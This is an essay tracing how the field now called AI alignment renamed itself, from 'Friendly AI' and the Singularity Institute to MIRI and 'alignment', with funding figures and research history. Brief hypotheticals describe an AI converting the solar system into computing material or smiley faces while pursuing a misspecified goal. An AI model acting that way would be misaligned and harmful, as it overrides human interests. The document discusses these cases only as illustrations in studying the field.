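# From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment": how the field renamed itself and what the new names changed

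## How a new name could change a research field, and how one would tell

AI alignment is the study of how to get good outcomes from very capable artificial intelligence. The term is now also commonly used in a narrower sense, for the study of how to make an AI model do what its users want. The people who took up the subject around 2000 called it "Friendly AI". They and their successors have since worked under the names "AI safety", "AI alignment", "AI existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism", and their oldest institute has changed its name once. The founders mainly feared existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

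That fear is older than any of the names. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation in 1960 and I. J. Good's remark in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. On 27 July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated purpose until 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders meant to build this machine themselves before someone less careful built a different kind.

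### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky began "Friendly AI" in September 2000 as a small companion to a longer paper. In April 2001 he told a mailing list that it was ready for comment and had grown to twice the length of the rest of the parent work (Yudkowsky 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). That June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) defined the term as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

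Because the definition covered machines far beyond the human level, Yudkowsky ruled out any design that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such a design might work for a while and would then fail completely. "Friendly" described only outward behaviour and did not mean copying the human instinct for friendship into a machine. He left the content of that behaviour largely open, remarking that twenty futurists would give twenty answers, but some cases were clear. For example, an AI is not Friendly if it is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole solar system into computing material to do so.

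Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed a fuller answer. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. To extrapolate a volition is to work out what someone would want if they knew more, thought for longer and were closer to the person they wish they were. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does this for humanity as a whole, allowing for how people would influence one another as they matured, and the AI acts where the results agree.

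Yudkowsky named three things that would weaken the case for acting. Spread is unpredictability in what a person would come to want, muddle is self-contradiction, and distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as they are now. All three count more heavily against steering humanity towards one particular future than against blocking a bad one. A strong and settled preference of 10% of people might cancel a weak and muddled preference of 60%, so coherence is not a majority vote. If human wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

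CEV described the goal, but Yudkowsky thought choosing it was easier than the engineering problem of giving a self-modifying machine a fixed goal without accidentally wiping out humanity. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He complained that the question of what a Friendly AI should want was fun to argue about and drew attention away from everything else.

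The later names are harder to date. MIRI announced its new name on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013), but several of the field's names have no exact starting date. For those, the table gives the period in which they came into use or the year of a text that spread them.

| Date | Name | Origin and scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Friendly AI | Yudkowsky's name for AI that benefits and does not harm humans, and for the study of how to build it |
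| January 2013 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | New name of the Singularity Institute |
| about 2015 | AI alignment | The field's main name since then; a close relative is "value alignment", Stuart Russell's phrase for giving machines objectives that match human values |
| 2016 | AI safety | A broad and older phrase that the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* spread among machine-learning researchers |
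| about 2018 | Intent alignment | Paul Christiano's narrower sense: an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants |
| 2020 | AI existential safety | A name from Andrew Critch and David Krueger's ARCHES paper, meant to single out work on existential risk |
| early 2020s | AI notkilleveryoneism | Yudkowsky's blunt replacement for "AI safety" and "AI alignment" |
| 2025 | AI security | The British government's replacement for "safety" in the name of its AI institute |

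### Leading and following

A new name might change a field by attracting people who would have stayed away under the old one and by leading existing researchers to work on different problems. Or the people and problems might change first, and somebody then finds a name for the work already under way. The two can also combine, as when a dozen people coin a name for their existing work and it later attracts thousands who do something else.

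One way a name could change a research field is by making people more or less comfortable being associated with it. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reports that, in market research before the Singularity Institute changed its name, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or partisan. That feeling may lead scientists to avoid work that would otherwise interest them. But this is the institute's own account of how people thought they might feel, and it does not establish that anyone turned down a job.

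A name also marks which work belongs to the field. Under the 2001 definition, an engineer who made self-driving cars more reliable by methods that would fail on a much smarter machine was not working on Friendly AI. The same engineer is working on AI safety in its broadest sense, and can apply for grants and jobs labeled "AI safety". The range of work a name covers can also change while the name stays the same. One example is dilution, in which a name spreads to work that its originators did not mean it to cover.

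A technical term can also mislead through its ordinary meaning. The alignment researcher Alex Turner made this complaint about his own field in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). He drew on an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who call part of a program UNDERSTAND and then persuade themselves that it understands. McDermott suggested renaming the part G0034 and seeing whether anyone still found the claim convincing. Turner applied this test to terms such as "agent", "optimal" and especially "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust a system's behaviour. In everyday speech, it is something one receives and wants, which makes it easy to predict that a trained system will pursue reward for its own sake. Turner thinks much of that prediction's plausibility comes from the word, and estimates that he lost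 about 3,000 hours to confusions of this sort.

Several readers accepted Turner's point about words but rejected his larger conclusion that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to word games. One replaced "reward" in an argument Turner had criticised with a clumsy neutral phrase, roughly "the thing that resulted in reinforcement", and thought the argument stood exactly as before. Another thought it better to police arguments than language. Turner replied that he had inferred confusion not just from vocabulary but also from talking to the people who used the words and finding matching mistakes in their reasoning. Outsiders cannot check those conversations, but they can repeat the substitution, which is a fair way to find out whether a conclusion depends on a name.

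Turner's examples are technical terms, but the names of whole fields can have the same problem, and "Friendly" had it from the start. Yudkowsky had to explain that the word did not refer to the friendship instinct, and he also had to deal with associations from films. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article on KurzweilAI.net, defined the word as "nice rather than hostile" and immediately turned to the villains of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on CEV opened with a "misleading terminology alert", in which he admitted that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate than "Artificial Intelligence", though he kept using "AI".

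### What happened to nanotechnology

*Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) describes names in other sciences that tie a range of research areas to a public concern or promise. Scientists use such a name to pitch their work to funders, and officials adopt it because they need something to fund. Once both sides use the name, programmes, journals and research centres grow up around it and keep it in use. But funders can later demand that the scientists deliver the benefits the name implied.

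The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, and Eric Drexler made it popular from 1986 with a vision of molecular machines that could copy themselves. Most chemists and physicists saw no need for the word. When the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope won a Nobel Prize in 1986, neither the press release nor their speech mentioned nanotechnology, although histories of the field now list that prize among its landmarks. After President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large American research programme, in early 2000, scientists began to stress the word in their funding proposals and research institutes added it to their names. Publishers had started 18 "nano" journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) reports that public funding rose tenfold in both the United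 States and the European Union between 2000 and 2005.

Much nanotechnology research was older than the name. Slate (2016) quoted one insider who called the word "a 14-letter fast-track to funding", and Drexler complained in *Nano a Gigantic Label* (2003) that scientists were relabelling what they had done for decades. Drexler was hardly neutral, since he was losing control of what the word meant at the time. The planning report for the American nanotechnology initiative is better evidence. The philosopher Joachim Schummer points out in *On the novelty of nanotechnology* that the report counted photography and catalysis as "old" nanotechnologies.

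The futurists who had made the word "nanotechnology" famous lost out. Granqvist and Laurila show that scientists borrowed the futurists' grand language to win the initiative, then dismissed self-replicating machines as fantasy. One biophysicist wanted the research community to "divorce itself from the lunatic fringe". Drexler's Foresight Institute received no government money, and by 2005 it had rewritten its mission in milder terms. Its co-founder Christine Peterson had anticipated this in 1998, writing that people seeking funding pick up attractive terms and the originators must then invent new ones: "we'll probably have to keep migrating." Drexler was also connected to Friendly AI, having supplied one of the two endorsements at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*.

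It is less clear whether the name changed the science. In the early 2000s most researchers working at the nanoscale still called themselves chemists, physicists and so on. Later, funders wanted practical benefits. A Dutch consortium that had presented its work as basic research gave way to a successor that had to relate much of its programme to energy, water, health and food. In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, the physicist Richard Jones at first suspected that scientists would relabel their work again if the fashion passed. On reflection he saw two lasting changes, easier cooperation between disciplines and a new taste for building working devices. Jones says only that these changes accompanied the label, as the funding did. This evidence suggests that the name followed the research and helped to bring in funding, which then changed some of the research. None of the names that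 AI researchers chose for themselves had a government programme of that size behind it at the outset, so any influence they had must have come less directly.

### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence help to show whether a new name changed the research or followed a change already under way: the order of events, texts by the same authors before and after a renaming, changes of direction without a new name, the testimony of participants, and other possible causes of the change.

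A name cannot have caused what happened before anyone used it, so dates are the place to start, though they need care. Institutes were already adding "nano" to their titles before Clinton spoke, and Rip and Voß remark that one can recognise a decisive event only in retrospect. Names also circulate in private before they appear in print. "Friendly AI" was the title of a planned paper some seven months before Yudkowsky offered the text for comment.

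The average paper in a field can also change because new people arrive, whatever the field is called. Comparing texts by the same authors avoids this problem. If one person wrote about the same problems with the same arguments before and after a renaming, the new name had little effect on that person's work. Anyone making this comparison has to watch for reissued texts, which can contain newer names. MIRI's present edition of *Creating Friendly AI* has the institute's new name on its cover, and its preface, dated 2001, invites comments at an intelligence.org address, although the institute's website was then at singinst.org. A note on the title page explains the change of name, but a search for early uses of "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" would still turn up this document, dated twelve years before the institute took that name.

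Sometimes a group changes direction and keeps its name. In 2007, according to Timelines Wiki, the Singularity Institute replaced its stated purpose of creating a Friendly AI, six years before it became MIRI. Such cases show that a group can change its aims without changing its name, though they don't prove that names have no effect. When a renaming and a change of aims coincide, the coincidence is therefore weaker evidence that the new name caused the change.

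Participants often say why they chose a name and what effect it had. What they wrote at the time is valuable evidence, even when it is partly publicity, but later recollections are much weaker. In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives about their firms' current strategies and, two years later, asked them what those strategies had been. Of the later accounts, 58% disagreed with the earlier ones. The errors seemed systematic, and Golden suggested that the executives had misremembered or wanted to put their past conduct in a good light. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined the study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and were less pessimistic, finding that retrospective reports are usable if the measure is reliable enough. A casual remark in an interview or a forum comment seldom meets that condition. People who recall the naming of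 an AI field may be describing their own motives from ten or more years earlier, knowing which name the field adopted. Granqvist and Laurila used their 16 interviews about nanotechnology to find leads and relied on newsletters, hearings and news reports for the history.

Other causes are the hardest to rule out, because they tend to appear at the same time as new names. In 2014, shortly before "alignment" became the usual word, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were speaking publicly about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, made AI safety a focus area in 2016, the year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and brought the subject to people who had never heard any of the names. Each of these could have contributed to any rise in recruits after 2015. It is therefore useful to compare people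 who were exposed to the causes separately, such as researchers who adopted the new word without new funding and those who accepted the funding but kept the old word.

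## The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2012 the Singularity Institute asked readers of its discussion website to suggest a new name. A potential supporter, wondering whether the institute's mission deserved his attention, had sent the short summary from its old website to an AI researcher. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, replied with a critique of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for his charts of exponential technological progress.

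The institute did not rely on those charts. It used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design, the improved machine finds further improvements, and so on until the machine far exceeds human ability. After the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, most people took the word to mean accelerating technological change in general. An intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change, but anyone explaining this to an outsider risked sounding as if they were taking sides in a dispute over doctrine.

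The candidate names included the Center for AI Safety, the I. J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. Readers liked Center for AI Safety best. They doubted outsiders would know who Good was, and one thought Beneficial Architectures Research sounded like an earthquake research group.

Some readers proposed names built on "Friendly AI", such as the Center for Friendly Artificial Intelligence Research. Others objected that "Friendly" was a technical term, and that outsiders, whom the new name was meant to reach, would misunderstand it and think the institute unsophisticated. "Safety" drew milder objections of the same kind. One reader found it slightly juvenile, and another preferred "risk reduction". A third thought both ideas made newcomers think of Hollywood, and wanted a name that implied advanced technical research and perhaps a university connection.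 The institute eventually chose a name of this kind, though it may have done so independently of the suggestion.

The evidence that the old name did harm was a handful of stories. One reader had seen a prestigious academic dismiss the institute because of its name. A sceptic asked whether anybody had rigorous evidence to justify such a costly and risky change. Another reader pointed out that the word "Singularity" also attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas, and thought it had led one of the institute's staff there. People who had joined because of the name had no reason to complain about it, so a collection of complaints would tend to exaggerate the damage.

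A more hostile reader argued that an honest organisation first changes its goals and plans, then looks for a name to describe them. For example, an institute might decide to work on self-driving cars and then start calling itself an AI safety institute. He considered a renaming dishonest if the organisation predicted how people would react and picked whichever words would bring in the most donations.

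### The sale of the Singularity Summit

When it asked for suggestions, the institute expected to keep its old name for at least another year. It changed sooner because Singularity University offered to buy the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute sold it. Kurzweil had co-founded the university to teach students and executives about fast-moving technologies. He had also helped to found the Summit, which started in 2006 and drew about 1,000 people a year, so the institute was partly responsible for the confusion it complained about.

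On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the conference and would acquire the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. The institute would continue "under a new brand to be determined". Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that a new name would prevent confusion between the two organisations.

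MIRI gave the same reason when it announced its new name on 30 January 2013. The researchers questioned in its market research had disliked narrow or "partisan" names. They had also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI pointed to the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study, whose names reveal almost nothing about their research. It said the new name suited its "shifting priorities toward more technical research", while its mission remained the same. MIRI did not say in the announcement how many people took part in the market research or what they were asked.

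The agreement with Singularity University therefore explains the timing of the name change, and the worry about reputation helps explain why the institute chose such a bland name.

### The order of events

From about 2006 the institute had put most of its effort into what it called movement-building, mainly through the Summit and its discussion website, Less Wrong. In mid-2012, when it began negotiating to sell the Summit to Singularity University, it provisionally decided to do less public outreach. Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that this decision depended on the sale, since without a buyer the institute would have kept running the Summit. By December 2012 it had also handed its courses in rational thinking to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

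The first research workshop took place from 11 to 18 November 2012. The participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, who was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They worked on how a machine could reason about itself. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot contain a correct definition of truth for its own sentences, because one could then write a sentence that asserted its own falsehood. The four participants gave each sentence a probability instead of labelling it true or false. A system can then know its own probabilities to any desired precision, though not exactly, and this small uncertainty avoids the paradox.

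The participants hoped that a similar method would help with a problem in Friendly AI. An AI that rewrites its own program needs a reason to trust the new version. If it trusts only what it can prove, Löb's theorem is an obstacle, because it implies that a consistent system cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. The AI therefore cannot justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way it does. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, and much of its research over the next few years was about it.

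The article about this workshop in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) was titled "A Week of Friendly AI Math at the Singularity Institute". By March, MIRI (2013) was describing the same week as "(what we now call) the 1st MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection". A reader who relied on the later title would think the workshop was held under the MIRI name, which the institute adopted two and a half months after the meeting.

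Muehlhauser announced a "pivot to research" in the December newsletter. He wrote that twelve years of movement-building had produced a community large enough for the institute to hire qualified researchers from, if it could afford them. Most of the money from the sale of the Summit would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". He also told Singularity University's readers that the institute was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. On 28 February, MIRI (2013) opened its new website and said the design reflected a recent shift away from movement-building.

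The institute had decided on research by December, but it settled on mathematics between January and March 2013, a period that overlapped with the renaming, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) preferred mathematics to philosophy and to strategic research, meaning the study of how AI might develop and what to do about it. It argued that good strategic research was hard to buy because few people knew enough to do it, whereas a mathematician could take up a clearly stated problem without agreeing with MIRI about the dangers of AI. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of the November result within hours of MIRI posting it.

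One participant gave other reasons in a private discussion, Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said he had turned from strategy to technical research because nobody else was going to do it, and because he expected some strategic insights to come only from technical work. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, in the April newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that the transition had been a goal for about a decade.

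None of these reasons involves the name, but the wish for academic acceptance seems to lie behind both the new name and the new work. MIRI chose a name that would not embarrass academics and problems they could work on without worrying about the end of the world. The sale also contributed to both, because it relieved the institute of its conference, gave it money for research and obliged it to find a new name. The new name therefore came at the same time as the new work but did not cause it. By the hostile reader's standard, the renaming was mostly honest because the plans changed first, though he would not have approved of MIRI testing how people would react.

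### Before and after

If the new name removed an obstacle, more researchers and donors should have come forward after January 2013. The table combines tax filings from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the nonprofit database of the American news organisation ProPublica, with workshop counts from MIRI's annual reviews and *Research Workshops*.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Research workshops |
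|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.76 million | $0.64 million | 1 |
| 2011 | $0.66 million | $0.96 million | none listed |
| 2012 | $1.01 million | $1.31 million | 1 |
| 2013 | $1.33 million | $0.70 million | 5 |
| 2014 | $1.24 million | $0.95 million | 1 |
| 2015 | $1.58 million | $1.65 million | 6 |
| 2016 | $2.28 million | $1.76 million | 9 |

Contributions rose by about a third in 2013 because of one new donor, Jed McCaleb, who gave about $525,000. Without him the total would have been roughly $800,000, less than the institute raised in its last year under the old name. In its review of 2014, MIRI called the gift a one-time outlier and said it had allowed the research programme to advance sooner than planned. Meanwhile, spending almost halved. The institute no longer had a large conference to pay for, and its income from programmes such as the Summit fell from $295,000 in 2012 to about $1,000.

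Several important donors gave under both names. Edwin Evans helped fund matching challenges, in which donors promise to match other people's gifts, in the winter of 2012 and the summer of 2014. The investor Peter Thiel led a $100,000 challenge in the winter of 2005–06, and his foundation contributed about $250,000 in 2014. Much larger grants came later from Open Philanthropy, which gave $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years from 2020, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The first of these grants came more than three years after the renaming, in the year Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, which is a much simpler explanation for the grant than the new name.

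The workshops changed more abruptly. MIRI held five in 2013, and 35 researchers took part. It opened an application form in June and received 227 serious applications by the end of the year. MIRI considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had had little or no contact with the institute before. Some of these newcomers might have hesitated to visit a Singularity Institute, but the old institute had never run a series of workshops like this, so there is no earlier number of applications to compare with.

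Eight people joined the original four for the April 2013 workshop. At least three of the eight had already worked with the institute when it was called the Singularity Institute, a name thought to put researchers off. The institute had made Benja Fallenstein a research associate in December 2012. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford had written a paper with one of its staff. Daniel Dewey, also of Oxford, had written a 2011 paper on value learning that Muehlhauser counted among the institute's own research.

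Some academics had also engaged with the institute under its old name. In December 2012 IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, invited its staff to a talk by visitors from the Singularity Institute and praised the institute and its Summit at length in the invitation. Eleven months later, Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA attended MIRI's workshop at Oxford. The academic publisher Springer even published a peer-reviewed book titled *Singularity Hypotheses*, which included three chapters by the institute's staff. They wrote these chapters in 2011 and 2012, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), so a count by publication year would credit work done under the old name to the new one.

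The most senior researchers remained scarce after the name change. In the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser reported that 15 of the 35 workshop participants had a doctorate and only three held a university post of assistant professor or higher. Almost all the participants were under 30. Leading researchers whom MIRI wanted to work with perhaps most often complained to him that the institute's work was not formal enough, or that it took more effort to understand than they wanted to make.

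MIRI hired slowly. It ended 2013 with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Fallenstein and Nate Soares, a Google engineer, joined as researchers in April 2014, and the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire followed in March 2015. All three had attended the 2013 workshops. Soares had prepared for his by studying textbooks from a list of recommended courses that MIRI had posted on its website in March 2013. He became executive director in 2015. MIRI could have offered him the reading list, the workshop and the job under its old name.

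The institute was also making itself a more convenient place to work. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013) describes a larger office two and a half blocks from the Berkeley campus and an exemption from the annual limit on H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought publicity from 2014, and Muehlhauser credited the book with explaining why the field should exist. By 2016 MIRI was running workshops with participants from Harvard, Princeton, Columbia and IBM Research, though researchers then had many other reasons to take an interest.

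Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its previous years together. This did not surprise him, since 2013 was the first year the institute had focused on publishing such research. He also thought Yudkowsky alone had produced far more from 2000 to 2012, most of it unpublished, than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013. MIRI counted 10 technical papers and reports for 2013 and 14 for 2014, although seven of the 2013 items were unusually short reports that followed a single workshop in December.

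Web traffic nearly doubled after the name change. The old domain, singularity.org, averaged 14,843 visitors a month from July 2012 to February 2013, and the new one, intelligence.org, averaged 28,613 from March. This is the best evidence that the new name attracted people, but it is weak, because MIRI had also redesigned the site and was publishing more on it. Its article "When Will AI Be Created?" and its interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson each had more than 13,000 readers. Newsletter subscriptions, which require a little more commitment than a visit, grew by less than 10% over the year.

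### What drew people in

Muehlhauser regularly asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI or the people around it. The most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction in which Yudkowsky gives Harry a scientific education. The Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, came second. He had started both before 2013. In his early years he had made his case directly to people interested in future technology, but found that few of them followed it. He then wrote for people who wanted to reason better, and these readers proved more likely to help.

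Muehlhauser's question was a good way to find out what had attracted people, but a poor test of the theory behind the renaming, that the old name put people off. Someone who first heard of the institute through Harry Potter might still have lost interest after learning its name. Detecting that effect would require asking people who had once rejected the institute and later changed their minds.

In the discussion under *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a reader wrote that they were finding claims about AI more plausible, partly because the institute had become better at communicating. Terms like "friendly" and "unfriendly" had previously seemed silly and anthropomorphic to them. This supports the people who had objected to "Friendly" in 2012, but the reader credited the change in how MIRI described its research, not the institute's name.

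The institute kept its old research vocabulary for well over a year after it took a neutral name. According to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), the institute still intended in June 2014 to invest more in its "Friendly AI (FAI) technical research agenda". It adopted "alignment" only afterwards.

Muehlhauser had mixed feelings about the term "Friendly AI." He had found earlier related work, under other names, for every open problem that Yudkowsky had described. For example, computer scientists who studied "adjustable autonomy" had long examined how much freedom to allow a machine. He concluded that outsiders could do much of the research without calling it Friendly AI, but he also found that people made more progress when they thought of it that way. A mathematician looking for a publishable theorem and a person trying to make a machine safe will pick different parts of the same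 problem, and the mathematician may pick a part that does not help with safety. If he was right, a field's name can affect what people work on, even where an institute's name does not.

### Changes of direction without a new name

The institute had already changed course more than once as the Singularity Institute. It sponsored Flare, a programming language for AI, from 2001 to 2003, and later spent most of its time on outreach. It has continued to change course as MIRI without changing its name again.

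In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, which *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes without technical details. Modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts millions of numbers a little at a time to reduce the system's errors. The resulting system may work very well, but its makers often cannot tell what it is doing. MIRI wanted to find a different basis for powerful AI, one that people could understand from the start. Its staff wrote experimental software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and continued their older theoretical research. They saw both as ways to become less confused about what "alignment" means. MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results by default.

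This changed both who joined MIRI and what they did. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to use only a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but could now make good use of excellent engineers from many backgrounds. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, arrived in 2018 and was the best-paid person in MIRI's tax filings for 2018 through 2021. Annual spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020. The change in recruits, methods and money was at least as large as the one in 2013, but nobody proposed a new name.

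MIRI may have kept its name partly because it did not need a new one. The name was general enough to cover almost any study of AI, as the researchers in its market research had advised. An institute with "Friendly AI" or "Safety" in its name might have faced more pressure to keep to that subject or rename itself. MIRI's later history therefore shows that a vague name places few limits on an institute, but it is weaker evidence about names that describe a goal.

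In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new research project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Progress had been too slow, given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for something new. MIRI's researchers continued to publish theory, including a new mathematical framework for agents whose hypotheses about the world do not include the true one.

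Donors also continued to support MIRI. By December 2020 it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year. Contributions reached $25.8 million in 2021, the year after it admitted failure. Much of this was cryptocurrency, including a gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. By the end of 2022 MIRI had 32 employees, according to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of its tax data.

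In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public communication. It had come to believe that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to stop or slow the development of the most capable systems. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive since 2023, announced the new priorities in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One reader welcomed them but wondered how the staff would adapt, since MIRI had presumably recruited many of them for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and the new work might need quite different skills.

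The tax filings suggest that only part of the staff changed. The people named for 2024 no longer include Kmett, but they still include Fallenstein and two other researchers known for mathematical work, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. MIRI also set up a new team to study the technical side of AI governance, such as how governments might enforce an agreement. It raised only about $600,000 in 2024, less than in any other year since at least 2010, and spent $6.5 million, mostly from reserves built up in 2021.

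This change reversed the one MIRI had made when it took its new name in 2013, when it left outreach to Oxford, Cambridge and others with more prestige so that it could concentrate on research. In 2024 it made outreach a priority again but kept its name. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025, and later that year MIRI appealed for donations on its website. The site's banner has since advertised *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in 2026.

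## "Friendly AI" becomes "alignment"

MIRI kept calling its research "Friendly AI" for almost two years after it changed its name. In March 2014, the philosophy journal *Think* published Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI*, and as late as October MIRI called three of its staff its "Friendly AI research team". In December it published a research agenda about making very capable machines "aligned" with human interests.

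### Four weeks in 2014

The agenda was partly a response to interest from outside MIRI. In its June 2014 plan, MIRI reported hearing that AI researchers had begun to take the subject seriously and were asking what they and their students could do about it. It credited this interest to publicity by groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, and to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, who had been talking to researchers at conferences. MIRI promised an overview of the "FAI technical agenda". It knew of the researchers' interest only secondhand, but they seem to have wanted problems to work on, and nothing in MIRI's account suggests that they wanted a better name.

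On 18 October, MIRI announced a "new problem area in Friendly AI research" in a post called *New paper* (2014). Drafts of the agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, worked out these dates years later from the drafts, which are better evidence than memory. He also found phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" in earlier drafts, so MIRI was describing machines as aligned before it used the word to name its subject.

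"Friendly AI" stayed in use a little longer. In December, before it had finished the agenda, MIRI announced an online forum in *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*. The announcement used "safety" in its title, "beneficial" in its opening lines, and "Friendly AI" to describe the technical problems the forum would cover. MIRI released the agenda on 23 December, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

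### Who proposed the word

Bensinger remembered that Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly as a name for the field. He later gave a longer account, after a brief talk with Yudkowsky. According to that account, Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace "the Friendly AI problem", and both disliked Bostrom's name for it, "the control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, and MIRI liked it.

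Bensinger advised readers to take this history with a grain of salt. He had shown it to Soares, who skimmed it and replied that it did not quite match his own recollections, though it might be better than nothing. Soares co-wrote the agenda, so his reservation matters. But the account also covered what MIRI had meant by the word and how its plans had changed, and Soares did not say which part he remembered differently.

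Someone who hosted Russell as a speaker asked him about the name and wrote that he said he did not coin it. This does not necessarily contradict Bensinger, because Russell could have suggested the word to colleagues without having invented it.

Russell used the word in print in *Of myths and moonshine*, which appeared on 14 November 2014 on Edge.org, a website where scientists and other writers discuss large questions. He worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen objective. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. It will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be terrible. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He wanted AI researchers to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with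 human values", and called this the value alignment problem.

The essay came out six days before the first date on which Bensinger found "aligned AI" in the drafts. The dates are consistent with MIRI having taken the word either from the essay, as one reader of Less Wrong later supposed, or from the earlier conversation that Bensinger remembered. The older drafts are slight evidence for the conversation, although people can write "aligned with" unprompted, as MIRI had occasionally done in earlier papers.

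The full phrase is at least twelve years older. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party delegates a task to another whose interests differ. Their principal was a person and their agent was a machine with limited perceptions and actions, so the two also understood the task in different terms. Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions that would allow the person to trust the machine, and proved that these can always be created. Their paper received very few citations. Russell may have read it, but nobody has produced evidence that he did. In 2004, other researchers were also writing about aligning a machine's objective with human utility.

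Most likely, several people arrived at an obvious metaphor, Russell drew MIRI's attention to it, and MIRI made it the name of a field. Russell himself did not use it consistently. He was soon writing about "robust and beneficial" AI, as in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and later about "provably beneficial" AI. The subtitle of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, includes "the problem of control", so if he disliked that phrase in 2014, he apparently no longer did.

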